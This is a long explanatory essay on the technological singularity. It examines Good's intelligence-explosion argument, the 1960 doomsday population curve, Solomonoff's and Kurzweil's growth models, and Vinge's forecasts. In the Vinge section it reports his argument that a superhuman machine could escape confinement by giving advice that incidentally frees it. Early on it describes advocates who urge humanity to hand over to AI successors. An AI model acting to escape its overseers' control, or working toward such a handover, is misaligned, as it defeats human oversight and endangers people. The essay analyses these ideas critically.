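# Is the Technological Singularity Near, and Would It Be the Next Step in Human Evolution?

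## The claim and the terms it depends on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances so fast that people can no longer use past experience to predict how human affairs will change. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) would drive it. In their view, AI systems would do more and more of the work of designing better AI systems until they produced superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

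The singularity was long a topic for futurists and science-fiction writers, but by 2026 the heads of large companies were describing it as something happening now. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said the world was already in the singularity and expected superintelligence to be very good for it. Others go further and describe machines as the next stage of life. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), an essay by a former believer, describes a small but growing group who regard humans as a stepping stone in evolution. One of them, Dan Faggella, argues that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

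The popular claim has four parts: runaway self-improvement by machines is possible, it is near, it would be a new stage of evolution, and people should welcome it. Each part can be true even if the next one is false.

Whether a singularity is possible, whether it is near, whether it would be a step in evolution and whether it would be welcome are separate questions. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a theorem from the theory of computation to show that a program can contain a full description of itself, simulate its own running and rewrite itself. But its review of the evidence on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, finds only partial versions of that ability. Even if an AI in some laboratory started doubling its own research speed every few weeks next year, a biologist might see a remarkable machine and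 no new stage of evolution if engineers still chose which version to keep and people went on having children as before. Evolution can also be unwelcome. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria evolved by any textbook standard, and hospitals work hard to get rid of them.

A person can also believe the singularity is near and completely reject the idea that it should be welcomed. Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in one post that superintelligence is arriving and that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

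The four parts also call for different kinds of evidence. Theory and known mechanisms bear on whether a singularity is possible, measurements and forecasts on whether it is near, biologists' definitions on whether it would count as evolution, and ethical argument on whether it should be welcomed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that in arguments about human extinction, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. The same caution applies to optimistic arguments about the singularity.

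### Three meanings of "singularity"

Much of the confusion about the singularity comes from the word itself. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings from the literature, in three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) had already published an essay by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that made much the same division and gave each meaning a modest form and a strong one.

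Accelerating change is the mildest of these ideas. Technology helps people make more technology, so technology changes faster today than it did 500 years ago, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form, progress follows curves so smooth that a forecaster can predict the date when a given technology will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a coming period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

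The relevant evidence for this meaning is long-run data on economic output, the price of computing and perhaps the gaps between major inventions, if people can agree on which inventions are major. The payments company Stripe used the term in a similar sense in August 2026, when it told investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Stripe meant a major inflection point in long-term trends. Its revenue had grown 41 percent in the first half of the year. But 88 percent of the companies on Forbes' list of fifty AI firms build on Stripe's platform, and the share of its revenue from AI and crypto companies had more than doubled in a year. The growth may therefore reflect a boom in AI spending rather than a change in the whole economy, and it is hardly evidence that AI systems are improving themselves.

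The idea of a prediction horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. The 2026 essay *Is This the Singularity?* explains it with an analogy to black holes. The equations that normally describe gravity stop making sense at the singularity inside a black hole, and Vinge thought that superhuman machines would likewise force people to discard their old models of the world. The modest form of the claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind, not just supply better gadgets. The strong form is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could foresee what a superhuman mind will do would have to be as clever as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who plays at its level.

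But an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A spectator who cannot guess a single move can still bet with confidence that Deep Blue will beat an amateur. Evidence that the future is becoming less predictable would have to come from forecasters' records. People who used to be right about technology or the economy would begin to miss by wide margins on the kinds of question they once handled well. Even then, one would have to rule out ordinary bad luck.

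An intelligence explosion is a proposed mechanism that goes back to an argument the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. If intelligence produces technology, then technology that raises intelligence feeds back on itself. Yudkowsky's strong form adds a threshold taken from nuclear chain reactions: each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a hundred improvements lead to 90 more, then 81, and the chain dies out after about a thousand in all. If the average is 1.1, a hundred improvements lead to 110 more, then 121, and the fiftieth round after the start brings nearly 12,000. The relevant evidence is how much each AI system speeds up work on its successor, and whether the next gain is as large as the last.

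The three modest claims support one another, but the strong ones are inconsistent. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone who extends it to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable. That forecast also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because there is no reason to expect machines that think at the speed of electronics to progress at the pace human engineers set.

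Zhang and colleagues treat the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build its successor, which is then better at building the next one. Humans may do much, little or none of the work. This account fits Good's idea well but doesn't fit accelerating change, which could continue for centuries with people doing all the inventing.

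Some of the public disagreement in 2026 stems from these differences. Altman expects a gradual transformation in which daily life still seems normal. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity had not arrived, because AI was not yet setting its own goals or sustaining itself. Both could be right, since they were applying different tests. Kurzweil's chapter describes a continuous curve that will become so steep that it looks like a rupture to people without enhanced minds. Quiroz-Gutierrez therefore oversimplifies a little in contrasting Altman's slow version with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's.

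### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. Singular growth is an extreme case of super-exponential growth in which the quantity in a model reaches infinity at a finite date. Every quantity in the table starts at 1.

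| Year | Linear (add 1 each year) | Exponential (double each year) | Super-exponential but not singular (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on) | Singular (each doubling takes half as long as the one before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | no finite value |

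The singular column has the lowest values for most of the six years and takes five years to catch up with the linear one. Its first doubling takes three years, the next eighteen months, and the next nine months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit within six years. One day before the end, the value is about 2,200, still below the column to its left. One hour before the end, it has passed 50,000.

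So the steepness of a curve doesn't show whether it is singular, and even a singular curve may not look steep until late. Short stretches of data can mislead for the same reason. Kurzweil points out that an exponential curve looks like a straight line when viewed over a brief period. In his example, a lake's owner sees lily pads on less than 1 percent of the water and leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later the pads cover the whole lake. He also argues that some technologies grow "double exponentially", meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such growth is super-exponential but stays finite at every date, and Kurzweil says the same of his own singularity.

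Sandberg notes that few people, if any, believe a real rate of progress will reach infinity. He still defends studying singular models, because they can describe growth accurately until something they leave out intervenes. Whether any real process could meet the conditions for singular growth, even for a time, is a separate mathematical question.

Two further patterns are easy to misread. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that is almost exponential at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling. Knowledge might grow this way if the number of useful facts is finite and the remaining ones become harder to find. Some writers use "singularity" for the midpoint of such a curve, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the word. Sandberg also describes a case with no acceleration. Machine ability rises steadily from far below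 the human level, and hardly anyone notices until it crosses the fairly narrow range between a weak human performer and a strong one. The crossing seems sudden to observers even though the pace hasn't changed, so surprise alone is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

### How developers make an AI model, and where AI can help

A large language model is a very large collection of numbers, with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the numbers, which start as random values. The model predicts what comes next in a passage of text, and the training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After trillions of words, the model can continue most kinds of text well. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems or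 programming exercises. For these tasks, the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Building an AI model takes four ingredients: computing power, data, algorithms and researchers' work. Computing power comes from specialised chips in data centres. Data includes text, images, computer code and practice tasks. Algorithms determine how the model arranges its numbers and how training adjusts them. Researchers come up with ideas, run experiments and work out what went wrong. A better algorithm can get the same result from fewer chips, so one ingredient can partly replace another. This has limits because researchers need chips to train the trial models that test their ideas. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips may make much less than ten times as much progress.

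AI can help with every ingredient. It can write code, propose and run experiments, produce and grade training data, search for better algorithms and help design chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* sorts these contributions into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data behind the next model; in the chip-technology loop, it improves chip designs; and in the chip-production loop, it helps make more chips. The loops differ in generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helped build. A turn of the software loop requires training a new model, whereas a turn of the production loop may require building a new factory. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and the production loop last. An explosion might need only software, or software and chip technology, or all three, so one could still be possible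 if the software loop proved too weak on its own.

Researchers have already built small loops that run without people. A review by Zhang and colleagues sorts them by what the AI can change. Some systems revise only their instructions or a draft answer. Others build up a memory of useful skills, adjust the model's weights, or rewrite the code that directs the model's work. Most of these loops level off quickly. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stops gaining after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited in the review, found that models without outside feedback fail to correct their own reasoning errors and often do worse after revising. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, depends on tests that humans designed.

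Training data is a further obstacle. When developers train each generation of models on the unfiltered output of the one before, rare and varied material drops out and quality decays, which researchers call model collapse. Outside checks probably help, because a program can discard code that fails its tests or a proof that contains a false step. No comparable filter exists for judgements about which research project is worth a year's work.

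These plateaus are evidence against a closed loop with today's methods, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory where AI does part of the research and people supply the missing judgement. That arrangement is also recursive self-improvement, although people do a large share of the work, and its speed depends on how much their part delays the rest.

### Natural selection

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals in a population differ, that offspring tend to inherit those differences, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. If one of a thousand bacteria resists a drug, and its line doubles each generation while the others only replace themselves, after ten generations there will be 1,024 resistant cells and 999 ordinary ones. The advantage would vanish with each generation if offspring did not inherit resistance, and resistance would stay rare, barring luck,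 if all the cells left equal numbers of offspring.

This process has no goal. The resistant cell did not arise because the population needed it, and if the drug disappears and resistance uses extra energy, ordinary cells may take over again. The process also has no built-in direction towards intelligence or complexity. Cave fish have lost their eyes and fleas have lost their ancestors' wings, and biologists count these losses as evolution just as much as the growth of the human brain.

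Kurzweil instead defines evolution as the creation of patterns of increasing order. He divides its history into six epochs, from physics and chemistry through biology, brains and technology to a merger of humans with machines and finally an intelligent universe. He sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Because his definition gives evolution a direction, it is easy to speak of a "next step". Natural selection, however, follows no fixed sequence of steps. Biologists do recognise a few major evolutionary transitions, in which separate reproducing units become parts of a larger one or inherited information passes on in a new way. They identify these transitions by what changed in reproduction and inheritance, and do not imply that the change is good for anyone.

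## 1958 to 1993: the first arguments and the first date

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through a second-hand report. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design some of the first electronic computers, died in 1957. In a memorial tribute, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of life were changing faster and faster. Ulam wrote that the change seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

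Many writers trace the idea of the technological singularity to this sentence, but their own claims go much further. The sentence describes only an appearance, with no date, no mechanism and no hint of intelligent machines. Ulam was paraphrasing, so nobody can tell how much of the wording was von Neumann's. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function doesn't settle towards any value, not even infinity. Both men knew the term, but one recollection isn't enough to tell whether either of them meant it literally. Vernor Vinge, who quoted the sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, not superhuman minds.

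### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The missing mechanism came from I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking codes during the Second World War. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he suggested that people could teach a machine about its own construction and that an "explosive development in science" would follow. He gave the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper that most later writers date to 1965. It runs as follows:

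1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

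The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine, but Good thought it was possible. He expected that a machine as intelligent as a person could become ultraintelligent at about double the cost, and he considered it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because none of its five steps includes a timescale.

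Good's definition nearly implies that the machine could design better machines. He compared it with any single person, but thousands of people design modern computers together, and a machine that beats each of them might still do less than all of them combined. However, its owners could make more copies, so this mostly affects the timing.

The serious gap in Good's argument is the step from machines that design better machines to an explosion. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. The next machine scores 115, the one after that 117.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 120. To get an explosion, he also needed each improvement to make the next one at least as easy, and he gave no argument for this. Philosophers discussed this missing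 premise from 2010 onwards, and economists later tried to measure it.

Computer chess offers some evidence on this point. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs since the 1980s on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time. Ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, even though computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. If intelligence in general behaves this way, a machine would need exponentially growing resources to improve at a steady pace.

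But the straight line depends partly on the choice of scale. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds rise exponentially. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so two people could look at the same series of machines and disagree about whether the gains were shrinking. The chess record is evidence about how much extra computing helps, but it can't show what a feedback loop would do, because chess programs didn't design their own successors.

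In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) objects that today's AI systems get better at goals people set for them, such as predicting the next piece of text, while the great advances in science came from new concepts. He asks what numerical target could have led an optimising program to discover calculus, or to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He also compares self-improving AI with the attempt to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components but can't yet get them to sustain one another.

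Both points are reasons to doubt that anyone is close to building an ultraintelligent machine. They don't weaken Good's inference, which assumes that such a machine exists, because a machine that couldn't invent concepts would not be ultraintelligent by his definition.

Good's proviso about docility is easy to overlook at the end of a long sentence. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, yet he expected people to learn from the machine itself how to control it. They would have to trust its advice before they had any independent way to check it.

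### A population curve that became infinite in 2026

Good offered no equation, but three researchers in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois had already published one with a similar feedback loop, for human population growth. In November 1960, five years before the usual date of Good's paper, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot wrote in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

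Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, since more animals then compete for the same food. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people. If N is the population, t is the date, and a₀ and k are constants, then:

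dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

K is another constant, which depends on a₀ and k. The three researchers fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They got k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Because k is close to 1, the population on the curve is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, which gives 2.7 billion people, compared with an actual population of about 3 billion.

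The equation fit the data very well, with a typical error of about 7 percent. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve also held up against data gathered after 1960. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes his own 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994.

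The table compares the curve with rounded United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% | 0.9% |
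| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% | 0.8% |

When 13 November 2026 came, there were about 8.3 billion people, and their number was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

The model's failure showed up much earlier in the growth rate than in the population total. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the curve's growth rate kept rising, and actual growth dropped below the curve's in about 1975. The population stayed above the curve until the early 1990s because it had built up a lead, so someone who checked only the total in 1990 would have thought the model was doing well.

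The model failed because its main assumption, that a larger population would grow faster, stopped being true. Couples chose to have smaller families as fewer children died and more women got schooling and contraception. Women had about five children on average in 1960 and now have a little over two. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for families of about that size. They thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, but most of the fall happened without one.

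Another explanation, from the physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, is that the model has no limit on resources. A follow-up, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, shows that a curve with an added limiting term fits the later data reasonably well. But the improved fit doesn't show what the limit was, because the extra term bends the curve downwards whatever the cause. Birth rates also fell during decades when food per person was rising.

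The 1960 paper gave its date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. That margin assumed the equation was right and covered only scatter in the population estimates. The blog post reports that a curve that reaches infinity in about 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17. In any case, the human population could not have followed the last part of the curve, because from the spring of 2025 it would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy lasts.

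In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defends models that reach infinity, as Sandberg does. He considers such a model successful if it beats simpler ones over a large range, even if it later stops applying. This is reasonable, but the range can be disappointingly small. The population has not even tripled since 1960, and its growth stopped accelerating within about ten years of the forecast. The model matched new data for thirty years, but that was not enough to show that anything extraordinary lay ahead.

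### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, applied the same kind of mathematics to computers that improve themselves. Ord gives the simplest version of his model. Suppose computers double in speed every two years because engineers keep working on them. Then AI programs take over the engineers' work, and they run on the very computers they are improving. After two years the computers are twice as fast, so the programs think twice as fast and finish the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on:

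2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

This growth is singular and reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year. The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes.

That series doesn't appear in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. His own model is about the cost of computing, which he expected to halve every four years, and it includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Then:

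dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c, where A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17

In words, cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper at a faster rate. Together, the two equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its growth rate depends on its square, so c becomes infinite at a finite date. This takes about four and a half years with R = 1, about 11 years with a tenth of the spending, and about 21 with a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because feedback produces most of the growth.

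Solomonoff also worked out when this might start. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost 10 million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match all the world's creative computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion dollars then and 100 million by 2025. With spending of 10 million dollars a year, the infinity would follow in about 2036. But this timetable covers only the hardware. Solomonoff thought researchers also needed a general theory of problem solving, which could take one to fifty years to find.

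He didn't believe in the infinity either. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and he instead expected at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years. He was most cautious about assuming that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past declines had depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and he admitted that his confidence in future inventions was a kind of faith.

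The four-year sum rests on several assumptions:

- The work doesn't get harder. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the steps take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the total is 8 years. If each takes twice as much work, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the faster thinking. Every doubling then takes two years, and there is no infinity. Ord points out that Moore's law did in fact need more and more researchers to keep it going.
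- No step has a minimum length. Suppose engineers need at least six months to build each new generation of chips. Then the steps take 2 years, 1 year, half a year, and half a year every time after that. There is again no infinity, although computers would still be about 65,000 times faster after ten years.
- Thinking is the only thing that takes time or money. Faster researchers may still have to wait for experiments, factories and investors.
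- Physics sets no limit on how fast computers can get.

The length of a step is the generation time, and Ord's analysis of when a true singularity is possible depends on how short that time can get.

The four-year argument was circulating on an internet mailing list by 1996, when Yudkowsky wrote that computer power would go to infinity four years after artificial researchers reached human ability. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a better reason to think that computer power would double every two years of the researchers' own, speeded-up time. Yudkowsky (1998) said the scenario only illustrated feedback and was not plausible in itself, because nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue for ever. He also complained that it counted increases in speed but not in intelligence.

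### Vinge's argument and his window

Vinge thought intelligence mattered more than speed. He first used the word "singularity" in this sense in a short 1983 essay for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote, in a passage that Klainerman quotes, that once people create minds greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

Ten years later he expanded the idea for a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

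He called the use of networks and interfaces to strengthen human minds "intelligence amplification". He thought it was probably an easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He estimated that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He also suggested that the internet might bring about the singularity first.

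Vinge based his argument that prediction fails on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would run such simulations faster still, and Vinge thought the result would be as far removed from human history as humans are from other animals. He reported that science-fiction writers already ran into what he called an opaque wall when they tried to imagine the future in detail, and that the wall was getting closer.

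Speed alone would not put the future beyond human understanding, though. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. The researchers in the four-year sum are superhuman only in the weak sense. They might produce a century of inventions in a few months, but people could eventually learn to understand those inventions. Vinge's argument about prediction requires strong superhumanity, for which he offered only analogies.

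A model can fail without the world becoming unpredictable. Von Foerster's curve failed completely, yet demographers still forecast the population several years ahead with small errors.

Vinge admired Good's argument but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. He considered confinement impractical because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, he argued, and competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He expected competition to defeat legal bans too, because a country that forbade the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. If he was right, people can't count on meeting Good's condition that the machine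 be docile.

Vinge gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years. "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030," he wrote. He meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, with runaway progress following soon after. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants thought hardware would match the human brain within ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought single nerve cells might do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers could be ten billion times too weak to match the brain.

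He also wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. That leveling off has not occurred. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers used more processors in parallel, and computing power per dollar kept growing.

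For Vinge's forecast to be right, greater-than-human intelligence must arrive by the end of 2030, by any of the four routes. A machine that beats people at chess or proves difficult theorems would count only if it was also superhuman in general. People could easily disagree about whether that has happened. Klainerman, for example, accepts that many of the mathematical proofs AI systems produced in 2026 are correct, but denies that they show an ability to invent new concepts and theories. If nothing fits Vinge's description by the end of 2030, his reading of the hardware trend will have been wrong, but that would not count against Good's argument, which never depended on a date.

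## 1999 to 2024: Kurzweil's growth curves and the merger with machines

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil set out a timetable for the singularity. He had built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, and he began charting technology trends because he thought most inventions failed through bad timing. Vinge had described an opaque wall across the future, but Kurzweil thought he could predict some of what would follow the singularity, and he expected people to still exist after it.

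Kurzweil set out his main idea, the law of accelerating returns, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) added equations and data. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) applied the law to the whole history of the universe, and a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), restated it.

### The law of accelerating returns

The law is based on feedback. People use the tools of one stage to make the tools of the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, and later engineers used computers to design much more complex ones in days.

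Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever, because each follows an S-shaped logistic curve. He argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. Suppose vacuum tubes can raise computing speed to 10 units before they level off, transistors to 100 and integrated circuits to 1,000, and each takes ten years to get there. Each curve flattens, but the best available machine still gets ten times faster every decade. Overall growth stays exponential only if each successor arrives on time and raises the ceiling by a similar factor.

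Computing had already changed technologies four times, from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 and then to build circuits in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes.

He also estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Counting each decade at its final rate gives a similar figure: ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460. But nobody can check the estimate, because there is no unit for measuring a "year of progress".

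Computing is easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted the speed that 1,000 dollars bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth was therefore faster than exponential, and he offered a model to explain why. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. C₁ and C₂ are constants. Then:

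V = C₁ × W

dW/dt = C₂ × N × V

If spending stays constant, V grows exponentially. Kurzweil assumed that spending also grows exponentially, because cheaper computing attracts more money, and this makes V a double exponential. (The solution he printed contains a slip. Its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the equations do give a double exponential when solved correctly.)

Kurzweil didn't expect a true infinity. In this model, V stays finite because spending follows a set schedule regardless of computing power. If spending rose in proportion to computing power, dW/dt would depend on W², and the model would reach infinity at a finite date, as Solomonoff's did.

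The model doesn't match his data very well, though. It makes the yearly growth rate of computing proportional to spending. On the curve he fitted, that rate rose 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, while the computer industry grew from a few projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in yearly revenue by 2005. The growth rate must therefore have risen much less than in proportion to spending, probably because the work got harder, a factor Kurzweil's equations leave out.

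### How he got 2029 and 2045

The curve Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines is:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000, on the curve | Time to double, on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | about 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | about 10^26 | 8 months |

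To compare this with a brain, he multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. That makes 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which the curve reaches late in 2023. In 2005 he used a rounder figure of 10^16 and a date of about 2020.

The 2029 date also depends on a forecast about software, because fast hardware is useless without the right software. Kurzweil expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail and work out how each region operates, which would give them good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years for combining the hardware and software, and expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. A computer passes if judges who exchange written messages with it and a person can't tell which is which.

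The date of 2045 comes from a longer extrapolation:

1. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations per second each make 10^26.
2. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars would buy 10^26 calculations per second.
3. The world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times 1,000 dollars.
4. One year's new computers would therefore have a billion times the power of all human brains in 2005.

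Kurzweil chose 2045 because he thought a billionfold increase would transform human abilities. Nothing special happens to the curve in that year. If he had used a millionfold increase as his threshold, the 2001 formula would have put the date about seven years earlier.

The same steepness means that some large errors have a limited effect on his dates. If the brain does 1,000 times more computing than he assumed, the formula moves the first milestone only from 2023 to 2032. But this depends on the rate of exponential growth continuing to rise, and by his own later figures growth stayed exponential without speeding up that way. In the 2024 book he put the gain since 2005 at about 11,200 times as much computing per dollar, a doubling roughly every 16 or 17 months. The 2001 formula implied a gain of more than 200,000 times by 2023.

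A comparison with a real product gives a similar result. In October 2022 the chip company Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 4090, for 1,599 dollars, or a little under 1,000 in 2001 money. It does about 83 trillion ordinary calculations per second, roughly 1/240 of Kurzweil's figure for a brain. On its simplest type of arithmetic, it reaches about 1/30 of that figure. But Kurzweil also mentioned estimates by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others that an efficient simulation would need only about a thousandth of the computing that the nerve cells could in theory perform. By that standard, the card was already more than fast enough. Nobody knows which standard is right, so the hardware milestone may have been reached years ago, or it may be years behind Kurzweil's prediction.

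### Six epochs and a merger

The six epochs into which Kurzweil divides evolution differ in where the information is.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human knowledge combined with machines |
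| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy far beyond Earth |

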